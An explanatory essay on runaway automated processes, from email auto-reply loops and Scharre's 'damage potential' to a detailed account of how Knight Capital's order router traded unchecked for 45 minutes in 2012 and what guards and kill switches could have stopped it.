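# Runaway automated processes that continue until a human stops them

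## What a runaway automated process is, and the ways one can end

A runaway automated process keeps repeating an unwanted action because it has no working rule of its own that would make it stop. Two cases are especially well documented. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the stock market for 45 minutes, and in 2011 the pricing rules of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until a textbook cost more than $23 million.

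A smaller and more familiar example is the mail loop. Anna goes on holiday and sets her email account to answer every message with a note that she is away. Ben sends her a question just before his own holiday, then sets up the same kind of reply. Anna's account answers Ben, Ben's account answers that reply, and the two accounts keep answering each other while Anna and Ben are away. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard, lists mail loops among the known faults of automatic responders and gives rules to prevent them. A responder should send the same notice to the same sender only once in several days (the suggested default is seven), and it should ignore any message whose header marks it as automatic. Either rule ends the exchange after one or two automatic replies.

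Some processes are designed to run forever. The main loop of an old cartridge game console, for example, has no exit and runs until someone cuts the power. An endless process becomes a problem when the repeated action is unwanted and the rule that should end it is missing or can never take effect. A loop that adds 0.1 to a number and stops only when the total equals exactly 1.1 will never stop on some machines, because binary arithmetic stores 0.1 only approximately and the total steps past 1.1. Engineers have no general way to screen for such faults, because no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will halt.

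Unlike a single large error, a runaway process spreads its harm over many repetitions, so the total harm depends on when someone interrupts it. As an example of a single error, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) mentions eight F-22 fighter jets whose onboard computers all shut down as the jets crossed the international date line. The aircraft were nearly lost, but the failure happened all at once, so reacting sooner could not have reduced it.

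A runaway process also differs from a system that pursues a goal, which tries another route if one is closed. Anna's account is not working toward a goal. If her provider refuses to carry the replies, the account does not find a second provider, and once Anna switches the responder off, it stays off. A runaway process is therefore fairly easy to stop once someone has found the right switch, and much of the harm depends on how long it takes to find it.

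### Four endings

Anna and Ben's loop could end in any of these ways:

- Its own stopping rule, meaning a condition inside the process that ends it when met, such as a count reaching its target. Moore's one notice a week is a rule of this sort.
- Exhaustion, where the process uses up or destroys what it needs to continue. Ben's mailbox fills, and his account has no new mail to answer.
- An automatic guard, which is a limit that someone installed in advance outside the process and that halts it without a human decision at the time. Ben's provider might cap the number of messages an account can send in an hour. A stock exchange's circuit breaker, which pauses trading when a price moves too far or too fast, is a guard on a larger scale.
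- Human intervention, where a person acts during the failure to halt or redirect the process. Anna looks at her phone and turns the responder off.

A runaway process by definition has no working stopping rule, so it seems that, borderline cases aside, only exhaustion, guards or people can end it. In the borderline cases, a rule works but counts something that has little to do with the harm, so the process may stop by itself after doing a good deal of damage.

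Guards and people are useful mostly because they are outside the process. A bug that disables a stopping rule is in the same program as the rule, so it may not affect a limit that runs elsewhere. A guard is also a human decision, but one made earlier by somebody who had imagined this failure or one like it. If someone is present when the process runs away, they can deal with a failure that nobody imagined.

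Exhaustion and a guard both stop a runaway process from growing, but a guard can leave the system usable. A fork bomb, for example, is a hostile program that only starts copies of itself. If nothing stops it, the copies fill the operating system's table of running processes and the whole machine slows or crashes, which is exhaustion. Since 2011, Linux has come with a guard against this, a default limit on the number of processes that can stop the copying while the computer still works.

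### Which ending comes first

The email loop will eventually stop even if neither Anna nor Ben intervenes, because storage or electricity will run out or somebody will stop paying for the account. The economist Herbert Stein (1997) stated the general point as a law: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." He coined it in the 1980s, in an argument about the balance-of-payments deficit, to answer people who thought an unsustainable trend called for steps to stop it, perhaps at once.

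Stein's law is true of runaway processes, but it is less reassuring than Stein thought because it leaves open when a process will stop. A process that is bound to stop next month can still do a month of harm, and whether that is tolerable depends on the process. Since every runaway process would eventually end without a human, it is more useful to ask which ending will come first and how much harm will occur before then.

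Each of the four endings can be assigned the time at which it would occur if the other three did not, or infinity if it is missing. The process ends at the earliest of these times. The ending with the next earliest time is the backstop, which would have ended the process if the actual ending had not occurred. Suppose Anna switches off her responder on Tuesday, Ben's mailbox would have filled on Thursday, and neither provider has a cap. Human intervention ended the loop, exhaustion was the backstop, and Anna spared Ben two days of messages. If the mailbox would have filled ten minutes after she switched off the responder, she would still have ended the loop, but it would hardly have mattered. Saying that a process "would have gone on until someone stopped it" therefore means that its backstop was distant. Such claims are harder to check than claims about what did happen, because the backstop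 did not occur.

A limit on the process need not limit the harm. A faulty pump that emptied its whole reservoir of a drug into a patient would soon stop, but the reservoir may hold several fatal doses. An unbounded process can also be harmless. A price on a web page can climb without limit and hurt nobody, as long as nobody pays it. We can conclude little from whether a process is bounded until we know how much harm each repetition does and to whom.

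### Damage potential

Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, was writing about weapons that would select and engage targets on their own, but he built his analysis on toasters, thermostats and cars, and it applies to other automated processes too. He defines risk as the probability of losing control of a system together with the consequence. The consequence is the damage the system could do until a human operator can correct it "or the autonomous system ceases operation". A runaway process can therefore end in two ways under his definition. An operator corrects it, or it halts by itself for any reason.

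Two pages later he defines the term for which the report is most useful here. Damage potential is the amount of damage a failing system could do before a human operator could take corrective action. The second half of the earlier definition has dropped out, but it returns through the list of things on which damage potential depends:

- the inherent hazard, which is a matter of both task and surroundings (a self-driving car is less dangerous on a closed track than in a crowded street);
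- the time from failure to corrective action;
- the speed at which the system acts;
- magazine depth, the total ordnance a weapon carries;
- geographic reach.

Hazard and speed together determine how fast harm accumulates, and reach determines how much is exposed to it. A weapon's magazine depth is an exhaustion limit, because the weapon stops firing when it runs out of ammunition.

Scharre illustrates these factors by imagining the same faulty targeting algorithm in three anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it is a single munition and can hit at most one wrong target. A hypothetical fully autonomous drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours with several missiles and keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out. This is a thought experiment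 with no measurements, but its ranking of the designs is hard to dispute. He adds that identical systems share their flaws, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, so the potential damage has to be added up across every copy in operation.

How soon a person can correct a runaway process depends on the type of human control. Scharre distinguishes three types. With a human in the loop (semi-autonomous operation), the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. With a human on the loop (supervised autonomous operation), the machine continues unless the person stops it. With a human out of the loop (fully autonomous operation), nobody can supervise the machine and intervene if it fails. The same device can move between types. The owner of a household thermostat is out of the loop while away from home, but on the loop if they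 can monitor and adjust it by phone.

If the person falls asleep, a machine with a human in the loop stops, while one with a human on the loop keeps going. Having a human in the loop amounts to a stopping rule after every step, so it is hard for a process to run away unless the person approves by habit. It does not prevent the first error. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, both times with humans in the loop. Scharre argues that the operators then regained control quickly, and that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more.

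A human can also be on the loop in name only. Scharre writes that in dense highway traffic, the steering wheel of an autonomous car gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control", because the car travels too far before the driver's hands reach the wheel.

### The cost of being late

The time to intervention runs from the start of the failure to the first corrective action that works. It has four parts, any of which can be slow: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve opened to release pressure and failed to close, and its indicator light also failed. According to Scharre, automatic safety systems and operators had all reacted within 13 seconds but had not fixed the cause. Diagnosis took far longer. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the sociologist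 Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, a newcomer had the insight that saved the rest of the core about two hours into the accident. Over half of the core melted. The operators' trained response had made matters worse in the meantime, which is why the time to intervention doesn't end at the first action taken.

Perrow calls systems that cannot absorb such delays tightly coupled. Their steps follow in a fixed order, processing cannot wait, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A dam is tightly coupled because one failed part brings down others, while a university is loosely coupled and can replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision.

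The harm done before a person steps in is the harm rate added up over the time to intervention. If h(t) is the harm per minute at time t, and T is the time to intervention, the total is

H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

If the process ends another way first, the sum stops there instead. The harm added by a delay depends on how h changes over time. In the simplest case, h is constant. A toilet whose fill valve sticks open lets through three to five gallons a minute, or about 4,000 gallons a day according to New York City's *Repair Your Leaking Toilets*, and it wastes as much on the second day as on the first. Then H = hT, so taking twice as long to stop it does twice the harm.

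Other processes compound, because each action sets off more than one further action. Email can do this too. Moore uses the programmers' phrase "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for a fault in which one received message causes several to go out, each of which triggers the same fault again. If the harm rate starts at h₀ and doubles every d minutes, the total is

H = (h₀d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

Two hypothetical processes both start by losing $100 a minute. One keeps losing money at that rate, while the other's rate doubles every five minutes.

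| Time to intervention | Constant rate | Rate doubling every 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | $1,000 | about $2,200 |
| 20 minutes | $2,000 | about $10,800 |
| 30 minutes | $3,000 | about $45,400 |
| 40 minutes | $4,000 | about $183,900 |

An operator who arrives at 40 minutes instead of 30 costs the first firm another $1,000 and the second about $138,500. Arriving at 25 minutes instead of 30 saves the second firm about half its loss. A compounding failure loses little money in its early minutes, when there is also least to notice.

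No real process keeps doubling for long. A compounding process quickly uses up whatever it feeds on, so the higher the rate of harm, the sooner it runs out, and the loss at the bottom of the right-hand column may be more money than the firm ever had. An automatic guard set at a fixed loss also trips sooner when losses mount faster, while a person still needs the same number of minutes to understand what is happening.

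## How Knight Capital's order router lost its stopping rule

Knight Capital carried out stock trades for other brokers. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost 440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), almost no orders from small American investors reached a stock exchange in 2012, because brokers sent them to Knight or a competitor, which filled them with its own computers. On the morning of 1 August that year, 212 small orders of this kind reached a piece of old code at Knight that could not register when an order was complete, and the code kept trading for about 45 minutes.

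The fullest account of the cause is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, so they were never tested at trial. The day after the failure, Knight Capital (2012) announced that the trouble came from its installation of trading software. The SEC's findings fit that announcement but are far more specific.

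### Parent and child orders

SMARS, Knight's automated order router, was the program that failed. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform, for example to buy 1,000 shares of a company. A single venue might not have 1,000 shares on offer at a good price, so SMARS sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues, depending on what was available there.

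A router must keep a running count of the shares its child orders have bought or sold, and stop when the count reaches the size of the parent order. The router has to apply this stopping rule itself because the market won't do it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router has already bought them in ten lots of 100, an exchange will still accept an eleventh order for 100 shares, because it looks like any other order.

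### How the count came loose

SMARS once had a function that Knight called Power Peg. The SEC describes how Power Peg stopped, but not what it was designed to do. A "cumulative quantity function" counted the shares as venues executed the child orders, and stopped the code from sending more orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where other code could still run it.

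In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code sequence so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer use the count. Knight did not retest Power Peg, which nobody was using, and the fault did no harm for the next seven years because nothing called the code.

The New York Stock Exchange announced that its Retail Liquidity Program would start on 1 August 2012. Fortune reported that about a third of the trading in shares listed on the exchange now took place elsewhere, and the exchange hoped to win some of it back. The SEC found that Knight was trying to let its customers join the program, although Fortune had guessed, a day after the failure, that Knight was trying to bypass it.

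Knight wrote new code for its order router, SMARS, to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag. A flag is a setting, here "yes" or "no", that determines which piece of code handles an order. "Yes" would call the new code on servers where Knight had deleted Power Peg, but would still call Power Peg on any server where it remained. The plan was therefore safe only if the update reached every server.

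SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. Engineers often stage releases this way so that a fault in the new code shows up on a few machines before it can affect the rest, but staging helped little here because the fault was in the old code. A Knight technician did not copy the new code to the eighth server, so that server kept Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission, although automated emails pointed to an error before the market opened on 1 August.

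The technician's failure to update one server should have caused only a small problem. If Power Peg's count had still worked, the eighth server would have handled its orders by an obsolete method and stopped when each one was full. The 2005 change broke that count, so when Knight's reuse of an old flag activated Power Peg on that server, the process ran away. With a new flag, the old code would presumably have ignored the setting and Power Peg would have stayed idle.

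Knight could have prevented the failure with little effort at several points. According to the SEC, a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled count, and a simple double-check in 2012 could have revealed the missed server. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would also have prevented it.

### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a parent order to buy 1,000 shares arrives with the flag set to "yes". (The numbers in this example are invented, but the sequence follows the SEC's description.) On any of the seven updated servers, the new code buys 1,000 shares and stops.

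On the eighth server, the flag calls Power Peg. Power Peg sends a child order for 100 shares, an exchange fills it, and Power Peg sends the next one. After ten of these, the customer has her 1,000 shares. In 2003, Power Peg would have stopped here because its count of filled shares would have matched the size of the parent order. In 2012, the shares it buys no longer add to any total it uses, so it keeps sending child orders no matter how many have been filled.

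The SEC did not publish the code, so we can only infer exactly how the move disabled the count. Most likely, SMARS now did its counting before Power Peg's repeated step, and so never counted what happened inside it. The SEC did find that the server sent child orders "without regard to the number of share executions" that Knight had already received.

Each parent order that reached Power Peg started a stream of child orders that continued until the failure ended, so every new parent order increased the overall rate of trading. The growth did not compound as it does in the worst mail loops, because child orders did not create new parent orders. An attempted repair made the problem worse by reactivating Power Peg on the other seven servers.

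Knight already had the information that should have stopped the trading. The SEC found that one part of the firm's order-handling system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but Knight's systems did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS kept buying and selling shares for 45 minutes. When the market reported a trade that did not match any unfilled part of a parent order, other software put the shares into a holding account, the 33 Account, which was not linked to any automatic limit on the firm's trading.

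Knight's system could therefore detect that an order had been filled, but the code still sending orders was not connected to the place where this was recorded. This fault may be harder to spot in a review than having no count at all, because an engineer who asked whether Knight kept track of filled orders would have been told, correctly, that it did.

The customers received the shares they had asked for, and Knight Capital announced that the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients. All trades beyond those that filled the original 212 orders belonged to Knight.

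### Four million trades

In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. An execution is a completed trade, and one order can produce several executions or none. The two counts are easy to confuse. In its press release, the SEC (2013) reported more than 4 million orders, but its settlement order lists 4 million executions.

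The following averages come from dividing these totals, not from the SEC. Each parent order led to about 18,900 executions totaling about 1.9 million shares. Knight's router completed about 1,500 trades a second, with about 100 shares in each. A single trade of that size would not have looked odd. The rate must have varied over the 45 minutes, and some parent orders surely produced far more trades than others.

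By the time the orders stopped, Knight had a net long position (shares it owned) of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and a net short position (shares it had sold without owning them) of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The two positions did not cancel out because they were in different companies. Knight had to sell the shares it owned and buy the shares it owed, and it stood to lose on both if prices returned to where they had been before its orders moved them.

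Knight's orders moved share prices. A large buyer uses up the cheapest shares on offer and then has to pay more for the next ones, while a large seller drives the price down in the same way. According to the SEC, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume in 75 of the stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of these, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight's router, SMARS, normally handled roughly 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares.

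Small companies' shares swung the most. Reuters' *Error by Knight Capital rips through U.S. stock market* reports that shares in Wizzard Software rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Large companies' shares moved too. The Daily Herald's *Glitch causes big swings in dozens of stocks* reports that shares in the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson dropped 12 percent, from $43.23 to $37.84.

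The SEC notes that some other market participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Someone trading Wizzard that morning could end up buying or selling at four times the previous day's price. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but, according to the trade magazine The Trade, cancelled the trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 in only six, including Wizzard, and Knight had to honour the rest.

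### The size of the loss

When the orders stopped after 45 minutes, Knight held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and its final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. The trades had pushed up the prices of many stocks, and the losses appear to have come when Knight sold the overvalued shares back into the market for less, according to Popper (2012), *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, in the New York Times. The short positions would have lost money if Knight sold shares at prices it had driven down and then paid more to buy them back.

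By the next day Knight had traded out of the whole position, and it announced a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. Popper put this at about $10 million a minute, but that is an average over the time the router was running, so stopping it ten minutes sooner would not necessarily have saved $100 million. The saving would have depended on which stocks Knight bought or sold in those ten minutes and how far it moved their prices.

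The $440 million was an early figure. In its third-quarter 2012 results, Knight Capital reported a cost of $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. Most of the increase came from the higher figure for trading losses. Knight Capital's audited *Statement of Financial Condition* for the year also gives $457.6 million as the loss from the "technology issue".

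The SEC wrote that Knight lost "over $460 million" from the unwanted positions. That total includes fees. The trading losses alone were just under $460 million, though the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. Some accounts of the same event give $440 million, but the higher figure is better.

The loss nearly put Knight out of business. Even the first estimate exceeded the firm's revenue of $289 million for the second quarter of 2012, and within a week Knight had raised $400 million from investors to restore its capital. Yet the loss was only about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in positions Knight had built up, and it averaged about $115 for each of the 4 million executions.

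## What ended Knight Capital's trading after 45 minutes

A person stopped Knight's order router at about 10:15 a.m., though published accounts differ on whether that person worked for Knight or the New York Stock Exchange. No automatic limit at Knight stopped the router. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions almost as soon as trading opened at 9:30, but the firm spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading.

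### Warnings before the open

Knight could have found the fault about an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some of the orders it had received for the exchange's new program were for pre-market trading, and between about 8:01 and the open, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about them. According to the SEC, each email referred to the router, SMARS, and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

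Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in. Nobody used them after the open either, when the technology team could have learned from them which program to check and which old function inside it. Even a careful reader might have taken "Power Peg disabled" as confirmation that a function Knight had abandoned in 2003 was off, and not asked why anything was still calling it.

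The 89 minutes before the open don't count towards the time to intervention, because the 212 orders had not yet started to run away. But this was the best time to intervene, since a technician could have updated the eighth server before Knight lost any money.

### Noticing and diagnosing

Knight noticed the problem soon after the market opened. Its main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed the positions the firm had built up through completed trades. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions collecting in the 33 Account, which held trades that matched no unfilled order.

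The exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, 2012). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the call at about 9:35. The Journal's unnamed sources said that Knight's traders and their supervisors then had trouble locating the problem in the firm's systems.

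PMON did little to help staff identify the program responsible. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not tell from a large balance which program had produced it. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

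Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and left it mainly to the technology team, which tried to repair the router while the market was open. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software failure, and Knight was using the new code in the market for the first time that morning. But without the new code, customers' orders triggered Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one. If Knight spread these orders evenly across its servers, new orders then triggered the fault at eight times the previous rate.

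The growth shows in the exchange's trading volume, which Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third, and it peaked at 9:58 at roughly six times the average. Some of the extra trading must have come from other firms reacting to Knight. The failed repair's share of the rise is unknown because the SEC doesn't say when the repair was attempted. Still, the router seems to have traded far less in its early minutes than later. If someone had shut it off at 9:35, when the exchange called, Knight would probably have held less than a ninth of the positions it ended up with.

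The technology team had to diagnose the fault to repair the router, SMARS, but someone could have disconnected it from the market without a diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Traders at other firms were baffled that nobody had done so. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if the problem had lasted even a minute or two.

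Knight may have hesitated because it was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) explains that other fast traders can switch off as soon as they sense trouble, while market makers must keep trading unless there is a major error. That is a good reason not to stop whenever prices look odd, but a poor reason to have stayed connected on 1 August, because millions of unintended orders are a major error.

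### Who cut off the orders

The SEC's order refers to the time when "Knight stopped sending the orders" but doesn't describe how this happened or name anyone who did it. Knight's announcements say only that the firm later removed the software. The Wall Street Journal attributes the stop to the exchange, which it says had to call Knight several times "before deciding to shut the firm off".

The SEC had investigated for more than a year and could demand documents, while the Journal relied on unnamed sources two weeks after the event. But the SEC's phrase comes from an introductory summary, and it would be a natural way to describe the end of the orders no matter who stopped them. Niederauer said that the exchange's systems had worked normally and had helped to reduce Knight's losses, according to Business Recorder's *NYSE net income down* (2012). His statement is consistent with the Journal's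 story but doesn't confirm it, and he had an obvious interest in making it.

Both accounts could be true. An exchange can refuse a firm's orders but cannot switch off the firm's router. Knight said the problem was limited to orders it sent to the New York Stock Exchange. If so, the exchange would have ended the trading by refusing them. The SEC says the orders went to "certain trading centers", and if there were several, Knight would have had to act as well. Volume dropped sharply after 9:58 but did not approach its recent average until 10:15, which is consistent with a shutdown in stages.

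Under either account, a person decided during the failure to cut off the orders, so human intervention ended it.

### The limits that did not act

Knight had several limits that might look, on paper, like automatic guards.

PMON displayed trades after they had happened, so it could not stop an order. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show each account's limit. An employee had to know the limit, compare it with the figure on the screen and then persuade someone to act.

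The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, meaning the value of the shares Knight owned in it plus the value of those it owed. Knight had not connected this limit to any control over its orders, so exceeding it did not stop them.

A third control automatically limited the price of an order to at most 9.5 percent above the best offer when buying, or at least 9.5 percent below the best bid when selling, measured when SMARS received the parent order. The limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212. Even if it had, it would not have helped much, because the router could have bought any number of shares as long as the price stayed within the band.

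The SEC mentions in a footnote that one Knight trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight therefore knew how to build such a control but had not built one for SMARS.

The firm also had a warning the year before. In October 2011 it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate real price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed that system to stop quoting after a trade, in effect adding a stopping rule, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders without limit.

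### What a linked limit would have done

Knight built up about $6.65 billion in positions over 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the 33 Account's $2 million limit would have stopped the trading in about a second if Knight had linked it to the router. The table applies the same average to larger limits and assumes a loss of 7 percent of the positions' value, roughly what Knight actually lost.

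| Limit on gross positions | Time to reach it | Loss at 7 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | about 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | about 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | just under 7 minutes | $70 million |
| No limit (what happened) | 45 minutes | about $460 million |

The times in the table are too short because the router traded more slowly at first, but this makes little difference in the top rows. Even at a fiftieth of the average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about 40 seconds, before anyone at the exchange had made a phone call. The losses are probably too high, because small positions move prices less than large ones.

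Knight might not have been able to keep a hard limit of $2 million in place. The account also collected positions from other sources, and if the limit had halted trading on busy but normal mornings, someone would soon have raised it or turned it off. The SEC does not report how large the account usually was. But even a limit of $1 billion, far too high to interfere with ordinary business, would have prevented most of Knight's loss.

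The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which needs no dollar figure. This check does the same job as the count that Power Peg had lost, but because the check sits outside Power Peg, the 2005 change could not have disabled it.

### The backstop

If nobody at Knight or the exchange had stopped the trading at 10:15, a person might still have stopped it later. If Knight cut off its own orders, the exchange was on the telephone and could have refused them. If the exchange cut them off, Knight's staff would presumably have found the fault or given up and disconnected the router.

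Without human intervention, the trading could have gone on for much longer. Circuit breakers halted trading in individual stocks whose prices had moved sharply, according to a statement by the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's notice. But at the time, these circuit breakers operated only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m., so they were off for the first third of the failure. Each one also paused a single stock for only a few minutes, while the router kept trading the others and could return to the paused stock afterwards.

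A shortage of capital would not have stopped the router that day either, because buyers of American shares in 2012 paid three business days after the trade, and SMARS did not check whether Knight could afford its purchases. A clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers until they settle, might have intervened once it saw the size of the positions, but that too would have required someone to decide to act. In its quarterly filing, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight reported that it had remained in good standing with its clearing houses.

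The only remaining backstop was the market's close at 4 p.m., 345 minutes after Knight's trading ended. If Knight had kept accumulating unwanted positions at the same average rate, it would have held about $58 billion of them by then, and a 7 percent loss on them would have been about $4 billion. The real loss could have been quite different, because prices would have moved further and other traders would have adapted. But Knight needed a rescue after losing about a tenth of $4 billion, so the close would have come too late to save the firm.

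### After the orders stopped

Knight still had to get rid of its unwanted positions quickly. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount, which freed up capital that Knight badly needed. Knight also asked the SEC for an exemption so that it would not have to buy back so many of the mistaken trades, but Lincoln Daily News (2012) reports that the attempt failed. Regulators had become stricter about cancelling mistaken trades since the flash crash of May 2010.

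The brokers TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade immediately stopped sending orders to Knight. TD Ameritrade and Scottrade resumed on Friday, two days after the failure. The New York Stock Exchange temporarily moved Knight's duties as a designated market maker, the firm responsible for orderly trading in particular stocks, to a competitor, GETCO (NYSE Euronext, 2012). Volume on Knight Match, one of Knight's trading systems, was 44 percent lower in August than in July (Gandel, 2012, *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*).

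In its quarterly filing, Knight wrote that there had been "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. On 6 August, investors supplied a $400 million rescue in exchange for preferred stock that they could convert into about 73 percent of the company's common shares. In the third quarter, Knight also wrote down its goodwill and other intangible assets by $143 million, separate from its trading losses. It merged with GETCO the following July.

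Knight reported in its filing that its brokerage subsidiaries had complied at all times with the rules on net capital, the liquid funds that a broker must hold. A year later, the SEC wrote of "significant net capital problems". Both statements may be right, because a firm can have serious problems and still stay above the minimum.

Most of these later losses depended on the size of the positions at 10:15, so a faster halt would have reduced them too. But even if the firm had stopped trading after five minutes, it would still have had customers to reassure and positions to sell.

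### What the rules already required

SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, had been in force for about a year when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 to make brokers with direct access to the markets control the risks of that access. Among other things, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would exceed limits on credit or capital, set in advance for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
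- block erroneous orders, including orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule therefore already called for the two controls Knight lacked: a linked capital limit and a check for repeated orders at the last point before orders reach the market.

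Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and judged them adequate. The SEC found that the assessment largely consisted of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. PMON would have passed such a test because it displayed positions. The assessment did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake he had not noticed.

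In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the failure had already cost the firm. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the loss, so the prospect of a fine probably would not have prevented it. A more thorough review might have, because someone would have had to ask which control could stop SMARS, Knight's order router.

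### How common runaway algorithms were

Knight's failure was unusually large, but trading algorithms often went out of control. In 2012 researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people and firms involved in high-speed trading, including technology vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchanges. Every exchange they interviewed had experienced at least one errant algorithm, according to *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), as had two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money and two of the four clearing brokers, which are responsible for settling their customers' trades. The researchers had not expected such incidents to be so common, and they found no clear pattern in the causes.

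One firm lost control of an algorithm twice. After the first incident, it added more checks before each trade. The second incident was caused by a bug that someone introduced while fixing the code behind the first. Knight's engineers also caused a new problem while attempting a fix, all within a single morning, when they removed the new code from the servers that were working correctly.

These figures come from a small group of interviewees, who may not be typical and were describing their own mistakes. The figures cover no fixed period, so they don't give a rate. Very few of the incidents became public, which suggests that most runaway algorithms ended before they could ruin anyone. The Chicago Fed did not report how each one ended, so it's unclear how many were caught by the firms' own limits and how many by a trader who happened to notice.

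According to the interviews, some firms had weak guards partly because every check takes time, and a firm that trades on speed may lose a trade to a competitor if it checks an order first. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies for this reason. Some clearing brokers relied entirely on the exchange to catch errors, although an exchange's checks may let erroneous orders through. One exchange said it could detect an algorithm that moved prices a lot, but not one that slowly added to its positions.

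The Chicago Fed proposed four controls that might have contained Knight's loss: limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given period, how large a position it can build up in a day, and how much money it can lose, plus a kill switch. A limit on the order rate seems especially suitable for a runaway process like Knight's, whose trades were unusual only in their number. A loss limit would have triggered later, because the router's own buying was holding up the prices of the shares it had bought.

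### Who should hold the switch

A kill switch lets a person or a program cut off a system's actions immediately. At a Senate hearing in September 2012, an industry witness described an automatic version, in which an exchange would shut off a firm that exceeded its trading limits, according to *Senate Banking Subcommittee Discusses Computerized Trading With Industry Experts*, a summary by the financial industry association SIFMA. Such a switch could have stopped Knight's trading more than half an hour sooner.

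IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reports that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, objected to a kill switch controlled by the market because it might shut down all of a firm's trading when only one part of it had failed. At an SEC meeting that October, a participant warned that an automated switch could destabilize the market by removing a firm that was helping to steady it, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”*.

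A market maker's sudden absence can make prices less stable, and a kill switch that fires by mistake causes a failure where there was none. These risks are reasons to cut off one router before the whole firm, and to set limits well above normal trading. Knight had put all its trading at risk by not having a switch for one program.

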